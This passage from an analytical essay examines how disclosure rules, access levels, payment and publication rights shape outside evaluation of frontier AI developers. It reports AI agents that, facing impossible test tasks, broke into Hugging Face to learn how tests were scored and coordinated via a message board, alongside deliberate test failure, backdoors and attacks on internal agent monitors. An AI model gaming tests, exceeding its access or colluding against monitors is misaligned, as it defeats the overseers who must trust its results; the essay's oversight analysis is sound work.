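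The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but under it, a developer that would rather not know what testing would find has little reason to help more evaluators qualify.

The code requires less disclosure to the public than to the regulator. Signatories publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks, but must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a disclosure duty works only if the state can find out what a firm knew, and these records would help it do so. But the records also preserve bad results, which may make some companies more reluctant to look for them.

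California's SB 53 lets developers write much of their own testing duty. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. When a developer releases a new model, the law also requires it to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under the framework, along with their results.

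Under SB 53, a developer that skips a test it has promised breaks the law. A developer that wants to avoid results it would have to disclose is therefore more likely to do so when writing its framework, by promising fewer tests or using vague wording. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions.

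This doesn't show that SB 53 made developers more cautious about what they promised. The companies published their frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and vague wording has other advantages, such as flexibility in a field that changes quickly. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. But the law gives developers little reason to make their promises more precise.

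*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted in June 2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If an auditor checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised, skipping them becomes riskier, even if the model has no flaws. But an audit that covers only those promises puts little pressure on a developer whose framework is vague.

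The California report also recommends safe harbors for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. A safe harbor protects outsiders who look for flaws, but doesn't make it less damaging for the developer to report flaws it finds itself. Whistleblower protection may do more against strategic ignorance, because an employee could reveal that managers had cancelled a test because they feared the result.

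### Have developers avoided tests?

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has skipped a safety test to avoid disclosing the result. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a skipped test produces no result that could leak. Disclosure duties are also too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

Evidence from other industries is mostly about concealment. Polinsky and Shavell mention lawsuits that accused drug, medical device, car and tobacco companies of failing to disclose risks. These cases show why governments might want disclosure duties, but not that those duties lead companies to test less. Dranove and Jin describe a drug company that limits its studies of side effects to avoid reporting them, but the example is hypothetical.

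AI developers have sometimes looked for or published unfavorable evidence about their own models, which counts against the idea that they always prefer ignorance. Anthropic widened its search for break-ins by its models after finding four, and OpenAI published unflattering test results in Astra's system card. But Anthropic was already under public scrutiny when it widened its search, so it may have had more to lose if someone else later found more break-ins.

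A short or narrow test isn't evidence of strategic ignorance either. SecureBio's short access to Astra could be explained just as well by a tight release schedule as by a wish not to know. Better evidence would be internal messages in which managers weighed the consequences of a bad result before cancelling a test. Regulators with the power to demand documents could look for these. Researchers could also check whether developers drop tests after a law requires them to publish the results, while continuing similar tests that the law doesn't cover.

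## How does the evaluators' access change the answer?

An outside evaluator may have only a customer's account, or it may work inside the company. Its level of access affects which claims it can support and how much of its work repeats what the developer's staff have already done.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. A developer can give a lot of one and little of another, so two evaluators with "deep access" may have very different kinds of access.

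### From a customer's account to a desk inside

At the lowest level, outsiders get no access before release. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before it came out. Evaluators can still test a model once it is public, but the results then come too late to affect the decision to release it. METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models this way, without help from the companies.

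The safeguards on a public model can also hide its capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5 and found that it refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score from that test would be weak evidence of what Fable 5 can do.

Evaluators can separate what a model is able to do from what its safeguards prevent if the developer also gives them a version without some of those safeguards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without its guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, which can help show whether a poor score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or a deliberate failure.

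All of this is still "black-box" access, because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, sometimes including the model's reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester could easily ask thousands of times without seeing it, but a tester with log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer. Grey-box testers may also be able to train the model further to see whether this reveals a dangerous ability.

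With "white-box" access, evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal states. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They describe tests for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These tests use gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes. Testers who can only prompt the model would probably need to guess the trigger.

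Information about the company lets evaluators draw conclusions that they couldn't draw from testing the model. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey of its staff because it saw documents and got answers to its questions. Prompting Claude would not have revealed the missing answer. Evaluators can also learn from interviews why staff chose a test or stopped trusting it. Reuters reported that METR proposed in October 2026 that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Privacy should make it easier for employees to disagree with their managers.

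An evaluator with employee-like access can also follow up on anything unexpected without negotiating for each new document. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

| What the evaluator gets | Claim it can support | What remains uncertain |
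|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | The product can do at least this much | What it could do without its safeguards |
| A version without some safeguards | The underlying model can do at least this much | Whether further training would bring out more |
| Reasoning traces | A low score probably reflects inability, refusal or deliberate failure | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
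| Internal documents and interviews | The developer's evidence does or doesn't support its conclusion | Evidence the developer didn't provide |
| Employee-like access | The company's tests and monitoring work as it claims, or they don't | Excluded subjects, and records nobody had time to read |

The rows can't be ranked from least to most access. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see the architecture of the company's models, so a white-box tester who had never visited might know more about a model's internals than they do.

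### Time, levels and tiers

Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, while the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and instead rely on basic prompting, existing tools and public benchmarks.

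A short deadline pushes evaluators towards public benchmarks, which add least to what the developer knows because its own staff can run them and often already have. With more time, evaluators can build tests that the developer doesn't have. But a longer evaluation takes more of the developer's time and may delay the release. The model may also change during the 20 days, in which case the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

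Charnock and colleagues combine the depth of model access with the amount of information to define three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, such as the developer's testing methods and how well its safety filters perform. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
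- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal evaluation reports. It might suit a very large jump in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the outside result.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. They are a proposal and don't bind the European Commission.

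Anthropic's October 2026 system has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information, and those in the third, so far only METR, get employee-like access. Publication rights also differ by tier.

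Anthropic's tiers therefore mostly describe an evaluator's relationship with the company, whereas AL1 to AL3 also specify what the evaluator can do with the model. Being in the top tier doesn't by itself establish AL3 access. A regulator that required "the highest level of access" without naming the scale could get an evaluator who has read every internal report but never examined the model's internals, or the reverse.

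### Ten days and eleven weeks

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an evaluator's conclusions depend on the type of access. In September, METR published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5. It had ten business days for the test, half the time the EU code suggests, and reached the model through an interface. From August to October, METR spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, with access to internal records and staff.

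The September test let METR observe the model first-hand, so if the model completed a task, METR could confirm that ability without relying on Anthropic's word. A failure was harder to interpret, because ten days might not have been enough to bring out the model's best performance. Even a perfect test of one model could not have shown how much faster Anthropic was developing the next one.

The eleven-week assessment could address that question, because METR saw the scores of successive unreleased models and could ask staff what had changed. But the scores were Anthropic's own, so an error in them could have carried over into METR's estimate. The shorter project gave METR more independent evidence in this respect.

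The two projects would have complemented each other better if METR had also tested a few of the unreleased models itself. Those tests would have checked the Anthropic scores that the longer assessment depended on most.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three subjects for future assessments: research acceleration, whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, and whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. All three require information about the company that evaluators can't get from a finished model.

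Such work can sometimes be done in weeks. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week project in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it published the results of a similar three-week project at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR reported new vulnerabilities both times. Customers can't attack a company's internal monitoring, so the testers' access probably mattered more than the time they had.

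### Six days at OpenAI

Evaluators' access can grow during an evaluation, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's summary, METR said on 28 July 2026 that outsiders investigating such an incident should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The next evening, two METR researchers and one from Redwood arrived at OpenAI for a two-day visit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their report. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they wrote a first report and raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August to resolve those questions and run more experiments.

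In their second report, the investigators noted that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited them for another two days, on 15 and 16 August, and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the agents' main message board. The new set overlapped with the old one, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as their number. A set chosen for signs of intrusion is a poor basis for estimating how many agents used the board without joining the attack. With the fuller set, Wijk and colleagues could also check for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

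On the last visit, the investigators also learned that they had misread a term that appeared throughout the messages. They had thought it was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they might have published a wrong account of who was coordinating whom.

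They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had started looking for ways to cheat because their test tasks were, by mistake, impossible. The agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI published its own report on the incident. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical history, and concentrated on what the agents were thinking and how they cooperated. They also gave an outside estimate of how complete the records were. Their report adds to OpenAI's, but the two do not independently confirm each other, because Wijk and colleagues used data that OpenAI had selected and OpenAI drew partly on their findings. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their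 job.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, excluding earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its plans to prevent a recurrence. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from each other so readily. The outside evaluators could hardly have learned this by prompting a model, but following it up was also outside the agreed scope, so they could not say whether the training was the cause.

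Even the material they had was far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Wijk and colleagues therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

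The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### When closer testers miss the same things

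Deeper access can help outside evaluators complement the developer's own staff. In the work on internal monitoring and the Hugging Face investigation, outsiders asked questions they could not have asked from a customer's account. But evaluators who use the developer's data, software and methods may also inherit its mistakes.

A simple calculation shows what this can cost. Suppose the developer's staff and the outsiders each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

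0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

A correlation of 0 means that one team's misses don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both teams miss exactly the same flaws. At 0.5, 12% of flaws get past both teams, three times as many as if their misses were independent, even though each team finds as many flaws as before.

Deeper access can still be worth it if it lets outsiders look for flaws they could not otherwise find. The next table uses 100 invented flaws, some of which are visible only from inside the company. Outsiders with limited access miss all of those, but which of the remaining flaws they miss is independent of which ones the staff miss. Outsiders with deep access can look for all 100. Every other miss rate stays at 20%.

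| Flaws visible only from inside | Missed by both: limited access | Missed by both: deep access, correlation 0.5 | Missed by both: deep access, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 50 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 75 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

If outsiders can already see everything relevant, moving them inside triples the number of flaws that nobody finds. If half the flaws are visible only from inside, moving them makes no difference to that number, and if more than half are, deep access is better despite the correlation. The case for employee-like access is therefore stronger for evaluating a company's monitoring or training than for finding jailbreaks of a public chatbot, which anyone with an account can look for.

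Nobody has measured these correlations for AI evaluators, but a shared setup could cause them. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex software for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The guide probably helped METR draw out more of the model's abilities, but if both teams rely on the same setup, both may miss an ability that different software would reveal. An evaluator could reduce this risk by using the developer's setup for some runs and its own for others.

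The last column shows how much such precautions could help. Outsiders can have deep access without adopting the developer's methods, particularly if they record their own findings before they see its results. They should also be able to choose some of the data themselves, because a sample selected by the developer may leave out whatever its staff didn't think to look for.

Even then, a second search for the same flaws is a substitute for the first in the strict sense, not a complement. Suppose every flaw found is worth the same. Outsiders with deep access would find 80 of the 100 flaws on their own, but they would add only 16 to the staff's 80 if the two groups' misses are independent, and 8 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Access is more likely to create complements when inside information changes how an outside result should be interpreted, as OpenAI's answers did for METR's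 test of GPT-5.

Access can also affect how thoroughly the developer tests. An evaluator who sees only the finished AI model can't tell whether the internal testing was careful, but one who reads the test records can act as an inspector. In the earlier model of the developer's incentives, such inspection encourages more internal testing.

### What access costs

Each person with access is a possible source of leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that evaluators may learn how to defeat its safety filters. An evaluator who works with several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Employees can do this too when they change jobs, but an evaluator such as METR may work with competing developers in the same month.

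Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server when a fault switched off its login check, leaving the server open to the public internet for several days. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. In the second incident, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, although some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle.

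The researcher in the first incident had no access to sensitive material, which limited the damage. METR (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels, from public information to material that only a few people inside METR may see. This separation reduces the harm from a single mistake but makes it harder for colleagues to check each other's conclusions.

Developers can use technical safeguards to limit what evaluators are able to take away. One is to let evaluators run tests on a model's internals through an interface, while its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because evaluators can run any analysis they like without copying the model. Other proposals protect the data or the computation:

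- A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without showing the evaluator the model or showing the developer the questions. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.
- A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a claim about its model or data without revealing the underlying details.
- Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of noise to a result, so that it reveals little about any one record.

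Charnock and colleagues think that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations. The tools also suit some evaluations better than others. An enclave could protect a set of secret biology questions but not a conversation with an engineer. Differential privacy works for averages over many records, so it wouldn't have suited the Hugging Face investigators, who needed to know exactly what individual agents had done.

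For that sort of work, developers can use more ordinary safeguards. They can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, log which files they open, and have them read the most sensitive documents on site. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but thought it was not yet feasible. By the autumn of 2026, METR was working on site at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to host several assessors.

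Moving the evaluators on site doesn't reduce the demands on the developer's staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers while the company was still investigating the incident. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard procedures, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a long negotiation over terms.

The evaluators' time is limited too. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. They could have AI do more of the reading, as the Hugging Face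 investigators did, but if they use the developer's own model, they may share its blind spots.

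## How do pay, selection and publication rights affect what outsiders add?

Even an evaluator with deep access can write an uninformative report. Developers choose which outsiders to admit, sometimes pay them, decide whether to invite them back and often have a say in what they publish. Each of these powers gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient with the developer, even if nobody asks it to.

### How a soft report loses its value

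Suppose 30 of 100 AI models have a serious problem and an evaluator can detect all 30. An honest evaluator writes favourable reports on only the other 70, while a lenient one also clears some of the 30.

| Share of problem models cleared | Favourable reports | Share of favourable reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 0% |
| 20% | 76 | 8% |
| 50% | 85 | 18% |
| 100% | 100 | 30% |

A regulator that allows a release only if the chance of a serious problem is below 10% could rely on an evaluator that clears a fifth of the problem models, but not on one that clears half. Above a limit of about 26%, the regulator would block every model whatever the report concluded. The developers of the 70 sound models would also lose out, because they could no longer prove that their models were sound.

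A lenient evaluator can also leave the developer knowing less about its own model, depending on the form the leniency takes. If the evaluator tells the developer everything in private and softens only the public report, the developer still learns everything the evaluator found. But if the evaluator avoids the tests most likely to embarrass the developer, neither the developer nor the public learns what those tests would have shown.

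Selective publication can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious problem and three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance of publishing one that misses the problem. With a single evaluator that is free to publish, the chance is 20%.

The wish to be invited back affects even evaluators who take no money. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research described this pressure in their work on the Hugging Face break-in. After hearing from OpenAI, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, the report lost nothing important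 to their conclusions. But they said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

An evaluator can publish a critical report and keep its access. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave it closer access than it gave any other evaluator. But this is one case, and METR's reputation was valuable to Anthropic, which might have found a less well-known group easier to drop.

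### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid.

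The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings, in what are called back-checks.
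- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues also had engineers take readings at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their skill or character.

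The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. They probably already knew roughly how much they polluted, so the new system mainly changed what the regulator would learn. A truthful outside report can therefore improve a firm's behaviour even if the firm learns nothing new from it.

The Gujarat experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received them all at once. Conditions were also favourable, since an engineer could measure a chimney's smoke again and the regulator could punish plants that broke the rules. AI evaluators often have no agreed measurement to repeat, and there may be no regulator to act on their results.

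The three main reforms would be difficult to apply to AI evaluation. Random assignment works if many auditors can do the same job, but a biology laboratory can't replace a group that studies scheming by AI models. Central payment would be easier to arrange. For back-checks, a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the first one's tests, or outside scientists could examine the evidence if the developer lets the evaluator publish it.

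### Honest certifiers who reveal little

Gujarat's auditors often lied, but a certifier can be uninformative without saying anything false. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a certifier that can learn a product's quality perfectly. It announces its fee and how much it will disclose, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Sellers already know the quality of their products, while buyers know only what the certifier tells them.

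For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 10 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worth 0. If the certifier reveals the exact quality, a seller will pay for a certificate only if the product is worth more than the fee. The certifier earns the most by charging 5, which half the sellers pay, for an average of 2.5 across all sellers.

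The certifier can nearly double its earnings by certifying every product and revealing nothing else, so buyers learn nothing about which products are good. Buyers then pay 5, the average value, for any certified product. Every seller will pay almost 5 for the certificate, because a product without one would sell for nothing.

If some products do more harm than good, the certifier gains by excluding them, so it reveals whether a product passes a minimum standard. It still has no reason to reveal by how much a product exceeds that standard. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

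An evaluator that depends on fees may prefer to sell a simple pass, which many developers would buy, rather than a detailed report that only the best would welcome. Under the White House Accord, a company promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and it could keep that promise regardless of the findings.

But the model doesn't fit today's AI evaluations closely. Customers rarely assume the worst about an AI system that no outsider has tested, so developers have less reason to buy a certificate. A developer also doesn't fully know its system's quality, so it may want a detailed result for its own use. A fee-paid evaluator might satisfy the developer by giving it a full private report and the public a short verdict.

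### Who pays AI evaluators?

According to ETV Bharat, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It does accept free access to their models and free tokens, and it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. This free use is worth money, particularly for research that runs many AI agents. Refusing it would make METR more independent but much less useful, because METR needs access to a model to evaluate it at all.

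CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donations mean METR doesn't have to rely on money from the developers it evaluates, but donors who worry about AI may have their own preferences about what it studies and finds.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

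Paying Accenture from a central pool would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but an unfavourable report could still damage its joint business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

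Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could probably survive without Anthropic's business, so it may meet that standard. It could still lose valuable business, though, and the standard doesn't cover that risk.

In an open letter in September, a group of evaluators argued for a stricter condition, under which an embedded evaluator would have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. They also asked for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories have an interest in the outcome because strict rules on commercial ties would favour independent nonprofits over consulting firms. But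 the rule would remove a conflict of interest, which disclosure alone does not do.

Some lawmakers want governments to license evaluators. The nonprofit Fathom has proposed Independent Verification Organizations, which a government would authorise to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In July, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes the idea. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related California bills. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff".

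Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators and let a government punish dishonest ones. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and many still filed false reports for the plants that hired them. If AI developers can choose and pay their licensed evaluators, those evaluators will have the same incentive to report what their clients want. The government would need to control how evaluators are assigned or paid, or check some of their work itself.

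### The October negotiations

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, all done under non-disclosure agreements and with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what METR found. By May 2026, METR had much better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

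In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand.

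The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Two proposals were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could reduce leaks, but they would also leave the evaluator with less information. Staff may speak less openly with a colleague watching, and METR could not have compared four companies if it had been allowed to work with only one.

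Both companies partly disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

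On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms for METR's embedded team. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

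Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier can also publish without approval, but those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's permission. A developer may reasonably be more careful with groups it hardly knows. Still, if it can block their reports, the public can't tell whether a missing report is unfinished or was blocked because the developer disliked the result. Letting every evaluator announce when a review starts and ends would reduce this uncertainty without revealing secrets.

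The table compares some of the terms. Tom's Guide gives those for METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Evaluation (2026) | Payment | Developer's control over the public text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, May | None | Could withhold non-public evidence, no editorial control |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5, September | None | Could review and edit the summary, METR approved the final text |
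| METR, research acceleration, November | None | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team, from October | None | Can make limited redactions, no prior approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Undecided in early October |

METR took no money for any of these projects, yet its publication rights varied widely, so refusing payment doesn't by itself give an evaluator control over its report.

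### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

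Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied sharing any. Wang thought the remaining staff would learn from the dismissals that they could be fired for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders did not explain what that breach was. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*,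 reported that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The public evidence doesn't show what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished useful cooperation. Both could be true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator in good faith.

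Whichever account of the dismissals is true, they could reduce what evaluators learn. Balesni said some former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who don't know what they may share have good reason to say less. Written rules about what staff may share with each evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team much like colleagues who work on alignment risk is a step towards such rules.

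The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and in November it named METR among its first embedded assessors. Critics found the programme's scope narrow, but no public evidence links its limits to the dismissals.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic shows how much a developer's right to redact can matter. According to a METR statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

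The public still got METR's main conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

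The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR reported no convincing evidence that bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would stop further progress within 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. An outside expert on computing power therefore can't check whether METR's latest view is better founded than its earlier ones.

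METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers could more easily take METR's word for a simple fact, such as a benchmark score, than for its interpretation of ambiguous evidence. If more people had seen that evidence, they might have found an interpretation that both groups had missed. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

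Before the report was redacted, Anthropic had already withheld relevant information from METR in a small number of cases because it judged the information too sensitive to share. Withholding information could make METR's conclusions wrong, whereas redacting the report only makes them harder to check.

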